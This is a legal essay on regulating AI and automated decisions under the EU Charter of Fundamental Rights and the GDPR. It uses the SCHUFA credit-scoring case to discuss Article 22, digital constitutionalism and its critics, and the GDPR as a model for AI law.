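# Constitutional rights and the GDPR as a framework for regulating AI and automated decisions

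## Fundamental rights, data protection law and automated decisions

When a lender in the European Union rejects a loan applicant because of a computer-generated credit score, two bodies of law are relevant to the decision. Fundamental rights law ranks above ordinary legislation and mainly limits what governments may do. Data protection law, mainly the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places duties on almost anyone who handles information about people, including companies and public bodies. Many lawyers and legislators want to govern artificial intelligence with these laws or others modelled on them. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the rejected applicant can demand, from whom, and on what legal basis.

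### A refused loan

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment only as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. The EU Court of Justice sets out these facts in its judgment, reprinted in Noguera (2024), *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay by grouping them with people who have comparable characteristics and assuming that they will all behave alike, so a score describes the group at least as much as the individual.

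She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how much weight it gave each one, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decide who gets a contract.

The lender generally would not know how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied making any decision, so she was nearly left with nobody to ask. In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces the score is already taking an automated decision. Under the GDPR, this means a decision about a person that is taken solely by automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that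 banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then sued the state, not SCHUFA, before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put its questions to the Court of Justice in October 2021. After the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges still had to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring. SCHUFA argued that it had already erased the score.

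### Rights against the state, and against companies

A fundamental right is one that law with constitutional status guarantees to individuals, so judges can review ordinary statutes and official acts against it. The main list of these rights in EU law is the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016). Four of its articles matter most for automated decisions.

Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone a separate right to the protection of personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law. People have the right to see their data and have it corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, ethnic origin, property, disability and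 age, which is relevant to credit scoring when the groups an agency constructs correspond to one of these characteristics. Under Article 47, anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated can seek an effective remedy before an independent tribunal, with legal aid if they could not otherwise afford to go to court.

Fundamental rights traditionally apply between the individual and the state, which lawyers call vertical effect. The Charter follows that pattern. Article 51 addresses it to the EU's institutions, and to the Member States only when they are implementing EU law, but does not mention companies. On the wording alone, OQ could hold Hesse's commissioner to the Charter, but she would need a further legal step to hold SCHUFA to it.

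Horizontal effect, the application of a fundamental right between private parties, would supply that step. OQ could then plead Article 8 against SCHUFA, even if no statute covered her situation. Lawyers disagree about how far courts should apply rights this way, because companies also have freedoms and, unlike governments, never agreed to a constitution's limits. Legislators can achieve a similar result with less controversy by writing the content of the right into ordinary law that binds companies. The GDPR does this for data protection, which is why OQ could make demands of SCHUFA at all.

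Most of these rights can be limited. The few absolute ones, such as the ban on torture, are not at issue in decisions like credit scoring. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the test for limits. A limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must pursue a legitimate aim, either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the protection of other people's rights. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well, and proportionate, meaning that the gain justifies the burden on the person.

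Germany's statute on credit scoring, Paragraph 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, can illustrate the steps. A court testing it against Article 8 would begin with the legal basis, which is already a difficulty because Paragraph 31 regulates how businesses use a score, not how an agency makes one. The Wiesbaden judges pointed this out in an argument about the GDPR rather than the Charter. The court would then ask whether borrowers keep the core of their protection, for instance some way to see and correct their data. The aim of sparing lenders from loans that will go bad is easy to accept. Necessity is harder, because the court would have to ask how much data a good forecast needs. Paragraph 31 does set some limits on data, including a ban on scores calculated from addresses alone and a requirement that the data be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. Finally, the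 judges would weigh the benefit to lenders against the harm to people who are refused credit.

The weighing of rights can favour the company, because the Charter also recognises the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and protects intellectual property (Article 17). A firm that wants to keep its scoring formula secret will rely on both.

### How the GDPR works

The GDPR has two aims that can conflict. It protects people's fundamental rights, in particular the right to data protection, and it secures the free movement of personal data within the EU, which Member States may not restrict on data protection grounds. It applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover national security, purely household activities, or the work of police and prosecutors, which a separate EU directive covers.

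The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identified indirectly, through a location or an online identifier, and data still count as personal if someone could link them back to a person with additional information. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation. The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and is responsible for what happens to them. A single case can involve several controllers. SCHUFA was the controller for OQ's score, and the lender was the controller for its later use of the score.

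A controller may process personal data only if it has at least one of six legal grounds: the person's consent; necessity for a contract with the person; a legal obligation; someone's vital interests; a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority; or a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest, the most flexible ground, allows processing without consent if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary and the person's own interests or rights do not override that interest. Public authorities may not rely on this ground for their official tasks. For credit scoring, the Court of Justice thought consent, contract and legitimate interest were the grounds likely to apply. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data revealing health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, which controllers may process only under listed exceptions.

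A legal ground is not enough by itself. The controller must also respect the principles of Article 5:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: process data legally and fairly, and be open with people about it.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified purposes and do not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: process only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data.
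- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: guard data against loss, damage and unauthorised use.
- Accountability: be able to prove compliance with all of the above.

Data subjects have the right to obtain their data, have errors corrected, have data erased in some circumstances, and object to certain processing. A controller must normally respond to a request within one month, free of charge, and may extend this by two months if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. This includes automated decisions based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness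 or performance at work.

Each Member State has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints and enforces the GDPR. Germany has several, including Hesse's commissioner. The authorities agree on common positions and settle their disputes in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). National courts review the authorities' decisions, and the Court of Justice has held that this review must be full, so judges may re-examine the substance of a rejected complaint. If a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which interprets the text. The national court then applies that interpretation to the case.

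For OQ, all this produces a set of claims against different parties, some of them firmer than others:

| From whom | What she can demand | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Her data, and correction of errors | GDPR Articles 15 and 16; the right behind them is in Charter Article 8 |
| SCHUFA, if its score counts as an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved; human intervention and a chance to contest the result | GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 |
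| The lender | The data that it holds on her, including the score it received | GDPR Article 15 |
| Hesse's commissioner | A decision on her complaint | GDPR Article 77; Charter Article 8(3) |
| The administrative court | Full review of the commissioner's decision | GDPR Article 78; Charter Article 47 |

The second row was the one she had to litigate for, and it is where most of the trouble with AI begins.

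### From the SAFARI scandal to the GDPR

The idea that decisions about people should not be left entirely to machines predates the GDPR by four decades. Celeste and De Gregorio's *Digital Humanism* traces the European rule on automated decisions to France's *Act n°78-17 of 6 January 1978 on Data Processing* (1978). The Act followed a political scandal, in which a news report revealed that the French government wanted to link the data it held on citizens through a unique identifier, in a database called SAFARI. Article 1 of the Act states that information technology "should be at the service of every citizen", and the GDPR's preamble echoes this in stating that data processing "should be designed to serve mankind".

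Article 2 of the French law barred courts from relying, even in part, on automated processing that defined someone's profile or personality when they judged human behaviour. Public administrations and private bodies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) shows that the legislators were thinking more about the future than about any system then in use. They had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that officials would stop judging for themselves and leave responsibility to the computer. They conceded that human judges make mistakes too, and their objection did not depend on the computer being less accurate.

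In 1983 the German government planned a census that would require residents to answer questions about their work, housing and religion or face a fine. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, individuals in principle decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their data. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may avoid a demonstration or a citizens' initiative for fear that the authorities will record their participation, which harms democracy as well as the individual. It also held that no data is insignificant under automatic processing, because anyone can combine a harmless detail with others.

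The judgment was more moderate than its reputation suggests. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the census, since a modern state needs statistics, but required additional safeguards. It struck down the provisions that let officials check the answers against civil registers and pass individual records to ministries and municipalities. Data collected for statistics has no single fixed purpose, so citizens can only be expected to answer if the state protects what they disclose. Using the same answers for day-to-day administration removed that protection. The court was applying the principle of proportionality, and Article 52(1) of the Charter later put a similar test into EU law. The judgment contributed nothing directly on automated decisions because, as Celeste and De Gregorio note, the court dealt with the collection and exchange of data, not with decisions made by machines.

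The French rule became European law through Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which obliged every Member State to adopt a version of it. The European Commission worried that institutions with extensive profiles would judge people by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 the Commission added that a computer's output looks so objective that "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to it. The final text was less strict than the French rule, allowing automated decisions in connection with contracts or where a law authorised them, with safeguards for the person. Article 15 included creditworthiness among its examples from the start.

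The EU first proclaimed the Charter in December 2000, with data protection as a separate right in Article 8, and the Charter gained the same legal force as the EU treaties in 2009. The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. During the negotiations, according to Djeffal, the European Parliament wanted to require human assessment wherever a decision with significant effects rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The compromise kept "solely" and dropped "predominantly". This wording explains much of the later litigation. In OQ's case, for example, Noguera observes that a bank employee had taken the final decision. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

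### The dispute over these laws

Four positions now compete on how to apply this body of law to AI. Supporters of digital constitutionalism hold that constitutional values should limit power over digital systems, whether a state or a company holds it. Others see the GDPR, with its enforceable rights and independent regulators, as the best available model for AI law. A third group argues that individual rights do not address the harms AI does to groups and society, and prefers to regulate risks before anyone complains, as the EU's AI Act does for certain systems. A fourth wants looser data protection rules so that companies can develop AI more easily. The Commission moved partly in this direction in November 2025 with its draft Digital Omnibus regulation on data laws (the Data Omnibus). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the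 proposed changes in the text of the GDPR. The four groups disagree on five questions: which decisions the law covers and whether human review helps, what explanations achieve, whether courts restrain governments, whether data protection law can govern general-purpose models (AI models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks), and whether anyone enforces the rights.

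## The case for constitutional limits on digital power

OQ never chose to deal with SCHUFA, but its score could determine whether she got a loan. Supporters of digital constitutionalism treat such power as a constitutional problem, whoever holds it. They disagree about the solution, and several critics doubt that the proposals should be called "constitutional".

### The argument

Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism*, starts from two basic functions of constitutional law: protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers. Modern constitutions focused on the state because it was then the dominant power. Companies had to respect individual rights only where the state required it.

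The case rests partly on a factual claim that large technology companies now decide who may use services people need to speak, work and find information. They write the rules, look for breaches and impose penalties, such as deleting a post or closing an account. Users can accept the terms or stay away, but they cannot negotiate. Celeste concedes that companies violated people's rights long before the internet, and claims only that violations are now more likely and more intense because a few firms control a substantial part of many people's everyday lives.

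Existing constitutional safeguards mostly concern the individual and the state, so they do not cover the digital power of companies. If the state was limited because it could interfere with people's rights, then constitutional values must also apply to a company with a similar ability to interfere.

This conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which few people would reject, is that legislators should respect constitutional values when they write laws for companies. The strong version is that constitutional rights have horizontal effect, binding companies even without such a law. This requires companies to be closely analogous to states, but there are obvious differences. A platform cannot imprison anyone or levy taxes, and its users can leave, though they lose something by leaving. OQ could not leave SCHUFA, because the lender had picked it. In this respect, credit scoring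 fits the argument better than the social networks that most of its supporters write about.

Celeste describes the change as a disturbed equilibrium. Digital technology makes some rights easier to exercise, creates new threats to rights and shifts power towards companies. Courts and legislators respond to each change, for example by recognising a right to internet access or passing data protection laws. However, Celeste's examples of responses to the shift in power are rules that let citizens see government documents online. These rules limit the state, although the argument was that companies had escaped control.

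### Which law should do the limiting

Early versions of the theory differ mainly on this question. Around 2000 the legal scholar Brian Fitzgerald wanted private law, such as contract, competition and intellectual property law, to restrain the people who write software. Paul Schiff Berman wanted American courts to apply the US Constitution to private actors online, although its rights normally bind only public bodies. Nicolas Suzor drew on both and coined the term "digital constitutionalism" in his 2010 doctoral thesis, according to *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* (Yilma, 2025).

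Suzor studied online communities, where the terms of service work as a kind of law, and later used the rule of law to test whether social media platforms govern legitimately. The test requires that users can know the rules in advance, so a platform that bans someone under an unpublished rule fails. It also requires that the platform apply its rules equally and give due process to anyone facing a penalty. In Suzor's model, judges enforce constitutional principles by developing contract law in line with them. SCHUFA would do badly on the test, since OQ could not find out which factors counted against her. But contract law would hardly help her, because she dealt with the lender and SCHUFA's contract was with its client.

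The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner's theory of societal constitutionalism holds that areas of society such as business, science and the media develop their own constitutional norms from below, and that state law gradually absorbs some of them. Angelo Golia applies this theory to digital technology. On this view, people can be harmed without anybody abusing their position, for instance through the constant pressure to turn information about them into profit. Elections and judicial review do little against such pressure, so organisations need internal procedures that let the people they affect challenge them. In credit scoring, for example, borrowers' groups might contest the criteria inside the agency. The theory does not explain why an agency whose customers are banks would agree to this unless legislators or public protest forced it to.

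Giovanni De Gregorio focuses more on the state and the EU. In *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism* (2025), Celeste summarises De Gregorio's history as a move from "digital liberalism", through a period of judicial activism, to digital constitutionalism. In the first phase, EU legislators wanted online business to grow. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, companies that merely transmitted or hosted other people's content were generally not liable for it.

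In the second phase, the Court of Justice went further than the legislators had. *Google Spain* (2014) concerned links to personal information that other websites had published. Google denied that it was the controller of that information. The Court held that it was, because a search engine can significantly affect people's privacy, and they would otherwise have incomplete protection under data protection law. In the third phase, legislators wrote such safeguards into regulations, including the GDPR and the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms. The names of the phases simplify the history, since the EU already had a data protection directive with a rule on automated decisions in 1995, at the start of the period described as liberal.

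Oreste Pollicino, who gives judges the leading role, examines whether the Court of Justice's case law on privacy and other digital rights is itself a route to digital constitutionalism. Courts can act when legislators are slow or divided, but they can decide only the cases that reach them, and OQ waited more than five years from her first complaint to the Court's ruling.

Celeste tries to reconcile these versions by distinguishing "digital constitutionalism" from "constitutionalisation", terms that earlier writers had used interchangeably. Celeste defines digital constitutionalism as an ideology that extends the values of present-day constitutionalism to a society shaped by digital technology. "Ideology" here means a structured set of values and ideals, without the Marxist suggestion of self-deception. Constitutionalisation is the process of putting those values into practice. With this distinction,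 someone can support the values while finding that a particular law or company has done little to implement them.

It also lets Celeste count many things as contributions to the process: constitutional amendments, judgments, ordinary statutes, campaigners' declarations and even companies' internal rules. Celeste compares them to pieces of a mosaic, each making up for gaps in the others. This reconciles most of the literature but makes it hard to say what falls outside the theory. It also groups together instruments of very unequal strength. OQ, for example, could rely on a statute in court, but could at most have cited a declaration to support her argument.

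### Horizontal effect in court

Horizontal effect is direct when a person relies on the fundamental right itself against a private party. It is indirect when a judge interprets an ordinary statute in light of that right, as the Court of Justice did with data protection law in *Google Spain*.

The Court accepted direct effect in *Egenberger* (2018), an employment case. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no religious denomination, applied for a job with a Protestant organisation in Germany. The advertisement asked for church membership, and she sued for compensation after the organisation did not invite her to an interview. An EU directive already prohibited religious discrimination at work, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. The Court held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter was sufficient in itself to give her a right she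 could rely on against the employer. The same was true of the right to effective judicial protection in Article 47. The German judges had to set aside any national law they could not interpret consistently with these rights.

Whether a Charter right has direct effect depends on how complete its wording is. In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court refused direct effect to Article 27, on informing and consulting workers, because that article needs further legislation to become fully effective.

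OQ would have a plausible claim under Article 21 if SCHUFA's method put her at a disadvantage because of her ethnic origin, for example, but she would have to show this without knowing the formula. It is less clear whether Article 8 has direct horizontal effect. It contains some concrete entitlements, but it also refers to a basis "laid down by law", which suggests that legislators must fill in part of it. Even if OQ could rely on Article 8 directly against SCHUFA, she would mostly gain rights that the GDPR already gives her. Article 8 guarantees access to personal data and correction of errors, but not an explanation of a score or human review.

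Judges can reach similar results through private law without mentioning fundamental rights. In 1999 the regional court in Bonn ordered the owner of an online chat forum to readmit a user he had banned. The owner had set no rules for the chat beforehand. The court relied on the general duty of good faith in the German civil code, although freedom of expression was an obvious alternative. Celeste reports that the scholar Vagias Karavas saw the judgment as a deliberate push for online communities to develop their own constitutions. That is a lot to read into an ordinary private law ruling. The result illustrates Suzor's idea well, since the owner could not punish someone under rules that did not yet exist. For OQ, good faith might at most have supported a claim against the lender.

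### Due process by legislation

Legislators can give individuals procedural rights against companies. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a user's post must normally give reasons, and must run a complaints system where the user can challenge the removal (the smallest firms are exempt). The GDPR does something comparable for personal data. Berman thought that only constitutional law could perform a constitutional function, and that ordinary law was for everyday problems. Celeste replies that ordinary law can also embody constitutional values. OQ's case supports Celeste, because nearly everything she could demand from SCHUFA came from a regulation.

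Legislation has an advantage over litigation because it applies before anyone sues and covers every company in its scope. It can also specify a procedure in far more detail than a court can derive from a one-sentence right.

One drawback De Gregorio points out is that these laws often leave the company to weigh the competing rights and interests. After *Google Spain*, Google had to decide in the first instance whether a person's privacy outweighed the public's interest in a link. A controller planning risky processing under the GDPR writes its own impact assessment, in which it weighs its interests against the rights of the people concerned. The legislator limits the company's power while giving it a task that resembles a judge's. How serious this is depends on whether a regulator or court later checks the result. OQ could at least ask Hesse's commissioner and then the administrative court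 to examine what SCHUFA had done.

### Internet bills of rights

Since the 1990s, campaigners, parliaments and international bodies have written dozens of declarations of rights for the internet. In 2015, Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser grouped them under the term "digital constitutionalism". According to Yilma, civil society groups proposed more than two-thirds of the declarations that Redeker and colleagues surveyed, mostly to influence policy and legislation.

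Most of these texts followed a scandal or a controversial bill. John Perry Barlow published his Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace in 1996 to protest the US Communications Decency Act. A larger number appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013. The later texts are more specific, and some include a right to use encryption, where earlier ones covered privacy in general terms.

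A few of these initiatives became law or came close. Brazil's *Marco Civil da Internet* of 2014 is a binding statute that establishes a right to internet access and sets rules on net neutrality and the liability of online intermediaries. Nigeria's legislature passed a digital rights bill, but the president never signed it. In Italy, the president of the Chamber of Deputies set up a committee of politicians, academics, journalists and industry representatives, which drafted a non-binding Declaration of Internet Rights. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for an online Magna Carta in 2014. This led to the 2019 Contract for the Web, which has nine principles for governments, companies and citizens and included contributions from Google and Microsoft. Little seems to have come of it since.

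Yilma credits the movement with considerable influence, for example on United Nations resolutions about digital privacy and on a 2019 declaration by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. That influence is difficult to separate from other causes. Yilma cites research by Agustín Rossi that the Snowden revelations turned the GDPR negotiations in favour of privacy, but the revelations could have done this without any bill of rights. Yilma also presents the EU's recent digital laws as products of the EU's Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, or of other such texts. At least two of these laws cannot be products of the Declaration, because the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in 2020 and the AI Act in 2021, before it put forward the Declaration in January 2022.

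OQ could not have sued anyone under a declaration. If these texts helped her at all, it was by making a stronger GDPR more likely years earlier.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty of its kind. It covers AI systems throughout their lifecycle where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet in use.

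The treaty is much stricter for governments than for companies. Under Article 3, each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which option it has chosen. SCHUFA scores people for banks, so it would fall under this looser rule, and a government might argue that its existing credit laws were appropriate measures.

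The chapter on remedies is more promising for OQ. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires parties to ensure, within their own legal systems, that people get enough information to contest decisions made "or substantially informed" by the system. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, and it took a ruling from the Court of Justice to bring her score within it. Under the convention's wording, it would matter much less that a bank employee took the final decision.

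For now this is mostly potential. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratifications are much rarer than signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists one for the EU but none for Canada, Japan, Iceland or Georgia, which have all signed.

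According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Even once in force, the treaty places its duties on governments, so OQ would still need a national or EU law that turned those duties into a claim against SCHUFA.

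### Objections to the constitutional label

Róisín Costello thinks the word "constitutionalism" does harm. Costello's minimum for constitutionalism, as Yilma sets it out, includes structural limits on whoever holds central power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights. Costello argues that the rules technology companies write for themselves satisfy at most the last of these.

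The main example is Facebook, now Meta, which used to call its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities". It later created an Oversight Board to review its hardest decisions about users' posts, and commentators compared the board to a supreme court. But the terms were still an ordinary contract written by the company. Users could sue over a breach, but they had no part in writing the contract and could not stop the company from changing it. Costello worries that users who hear constitutional language will assume they have constitutional protection, and prefers the term "private policy". Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller add that the constitutional label can strengthen the private power that the theory was meant to limit.

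Celeste answers that a company may use constitutional language for marketing, but scholars use constitutionalism to measure how far the company has adopted real safeguards. Facebook once said it would let users vote on its terms, and Celeste argues that keeping this promise would have been a step forward. The Oversight Board is a partial step because it includes outside experts but remains under the company's control. Calling either one a move towards constitutionalisation does not mean that Facebook has a constitution.

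That is a fair defence of the scholars, but a litmus test is only useful if something can fail it. Celeste does not set a minimum standard that a company's safeguards must meet to count, and Costello's list would be a good candidate. Costello's objection is strong against self-regulation, but it has much less force against laws that outsiders impose on companies and that courts can enforce. For example, the Court of Justice's ruling that SCHUFA's scoring could count as an automated decision was unlikely to be mistaken for a company granting rights voluntarily.

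Yilma, a founding member of an academic network on digital constitutionalism, defends the idea differently. Companies, the focus of critics such as Costello, wrote only a small share of the bills of rights from which the idea grew. Yilma proposes calling digital constitutionalism a discourse instead of an ideology. It is an unfinished conversation in which governments, campaigners and companies urge change, which comes slowly, if at all. The word "ideology" suggests a unity that the movement has never had, and strengthens the suspicion that companies are behind it.

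This deals with Costello's complaint by claiming much less, since nobody expects a conversation to have structural limits or binding rules. But Yilma also has to treat the GDPR and the Digital Services Act as results of digital constitutionalism rather than part of it, and criticises De Gregorio for confusing the two. Those laws are what constrain companies, so a theory that leaves them out explains how people campaign for limits on digital power but offers little on what the limits should contain. Yilma was also once more sceptical of the campaigning. Celeste cites earlier work in which Yilma warned of an "inflation" of rights, with new declarations repeating what existing constitutions cover.

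### Objections to the diagnosis

Petros Terzis accepts that companies are too powerful but argues that digital constitutionalists misunderstand why. He thinks law helped build corporate power from the start, whereas they tend to write as if technology had grown up without law and law must now catch up. Transnational companies have been gaining power with legal help since the nineteenth century. More recently, the European Commission allowed Google to buy the advertising firm DoubleClick, which helped Google dominate online advertising. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing can be a legitimate interest.

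Terzis also thinks that the theory starts too late. Companies make the important choices when they design products and decide how to earn money from them. By the time rights become relevant, users can dispute whether a cookie banner complies with the GDPR, but not whether a business model should depend on tracking them. A constitution might simply stabilise what companies have already chosen.

The first objection is right about the history. De Gregorio's own first phase rests on a directive that helped online companies grow by shielding them from liability. But more law could still be useful, because if legal rules created a power, other legal rules can reduce it. Terzis's point about design is harder to answer. Yilma responds mainly that Terzis relies on De Gregorio's overly broad version of the theory, which doesn't address the point itself. For example, if OQ exercised her rights with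 complete success, she could learn the logic behind her score and contest the result, but she would have no say in whether lenders should judge people by the behaviour of others who resemble them.

Golia criticises the movement from within, arguing that most digital constitutionalists assume, as liberal theories of the state do, that public and private are sharply separated, that individuals choose freely, and that courts are the main protectors of rights. They then talk of restoring a balance that digital technology upset, but Golia denies that this balance ever existed. In Golia's view, private organisations already controlled people's lives before the internet, and the technology has made an old problem easier to see. Golia also finds Celeste's neutral notion of ideology too "sanitised", because it barely accounts for how technology shapes the people who live with it.

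Celeste replies that the lost equilibrium was one of norms, not of facts, because existing constitutional rules addressed the problems of the pre-digital world, even if reality often fell short of them, but do not address the new ones. On credit scoring, at least, the evidence favours Golia. EU legislators already thought in 1995 that it needed regulating, and it is hard to find an earlier period in which constitutional rules kept private scoring under control.

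Some lawyers object that constitutions belong to states, and that extending the concept to companies empties it of meaning. Celeste calls this a "new battlefield for old enemies", since opponents of global constitutionalism used the same arguments earlier. Even if so, the objection could still be a good one. Celeste replies more convincingly that constitutional tools outside the state are meant to supplement state constitutions where those fall short, and need not copy them. Whether a given tool does this has to be checked case by case.

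### A European digital constitution?

The most recent defence treats the EU's digital laws themselves as constitutional. In *Standing up for the European Digital Constitution* (*Common Market Law Review*), Iliopoulou-Penot (2026) argues against the view that these laws hold back innovation and weaken the EU in world politics. Pressure to cut them back comes from inside and outside the EU. Iliopoulou-Penot regards them as an asset that helps protect free markets, the integrity of public debate, and people's ability to act for themselves, individually and together. This holds only if the EU implements and enforces the rules properly.

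Calling these laws a constitution is more a political argument than a legal description. Legislators can normally change a constitution only by a special procedure, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the GDPR by the ordinary legislative procedure, as the Commission has proposed in its Data Omnibus. The Charter ranks above the GDPR. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that required telecommunications companies to store data about everyone's communications, because it interfered with the rights in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter more than was necessary. The Court could strike down an amendment to the GDPR for the same reason.

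For someone like OQ, this would protect the rights to access and correction better than the rights to explanation and human review, which appear only in ordinary legislation. A court might decide that Article 8 also requires explanation and human review, but its text does not forbid legislators from weakening them.

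## The case for the GDPR as a model for AI law

The GDPR never mentions artificial intelligence, but it let OQ question SCHUFA about her score. Those who want AI law to follow the GDPR see this as an advantage. They would copy its general duties, which apply to anyone who handles personal data, whatever the technology, and its rights, which individuals can enforce.

### Broad duties and individual rights

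Under recital 15 of the GDPR, reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, protection should be "technologically neutral" so that companies can't escape the rules by changing their methods. A lender that replaces a simple points system with a neural network therefore keeps the same duties. The AI Act shows the difficulty of sorting AI systems by intended use, as the Commission's 2021 proposal did. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

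Neutral wording also has a drawback, since someone must work out what "fair" or "necessary" means for each new technique. OQ waited five years for one such answer. The GDPR's neutrality is also politically fragile. The Data Omnibus would let developers of AI systems process some sensitive data under a special exception. Latvia warned in March 2026 that an exception for a single technology risks undermining that neutrality (Council of the EU, 2026).

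The GDPR also binds an unusually broad range of organizations. Largely the same rules apply to a welfare office, a credit agency, and a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU. In *Algorithmic Scoring And The CJEU Decision On Shufa*, Uzan-Naulin (2024) warned Canadian businesses operating in the EU that the SCHUFA ruling would affect them directly.

The best argument for the model is how its parts fit together. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) starts with the reasons for regulating algorithms. The most common are instrumental, meaning that they aim to prevent error, bias and other bad results. Audits and technical standards suit this purpose because detecting bias usually requires comparing thousands of decisions. OQ, for example, could not tell from her own file whether SCHUFA's method put women at a disadvantage.

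Even if an audit found no bias, other concerns would remain. Scoring a person treats her as a member of a category and gives her no say in how she is described, which Kaminski calls a dignitary concern. The justificatory concern is that people should be able to examine the reasons for a decision and judge whether those reasons are legitimate. A human can consider a fact that nobody thought to give the machine, such as that a speeding driver was on the way to hospital. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address these two concerns.

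Kaminski therefore proposes "binary governance", which combines due process rights for individuals with systemic regulation that public authorities and companies develop together. The GDPR does both. It gives individuals rights of access, correction and challenge, and it also provides for impact assessments, codes of conduct, certification and data protection officers, who advise an organisation on compliance from inside. An organisation's duties under the GDPR apply even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA needed a legal ground for scoring OQ before she asked about it.

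Kaminski also finds a serious flaw in the GDPR. It mostly brings together regulators and the companies they regulate, and leaves out campaigners and outside experts, according to passages of the article reproduced in Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance*. Individual rights then serve a second purpose, because access requests become one of the few ways for outsiders to find out how a system behaves. In 2018, for example, two German organisations, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate copies for analysis. Such projects can work, but Kaminski notes that they take a lot of time and coordination.

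### A credit score from design to review

An agency like SCHUFA might want to replace its scoring formula, which uses weights chosen by an analyst, with a machine-learning model that finds patterns in past loans. The GDPR's principles would affect the project from the start of planning.

Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires a controller to build in safeguards when it decides how to process data, and to maintain them afterwards. How much it must do depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people. By default, the system may use only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much the agency collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. The agency might replace names with codes in the training data, record which model version produced each score, and let staff correct an entry and recalculate the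 score. It might also choose a model simple enough to explain, even if a more complex one would predict slightly better.

Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, argues that the broad wording of Article 25 of the GDPR makes it particularly hard to turn into concrete requirements. The article also binds only controllers, while the preamble merely encourages software makers to take data protection into account. A bank that buys a finished scoring product is therefore answerable for the product's design, even though it had no part in it.

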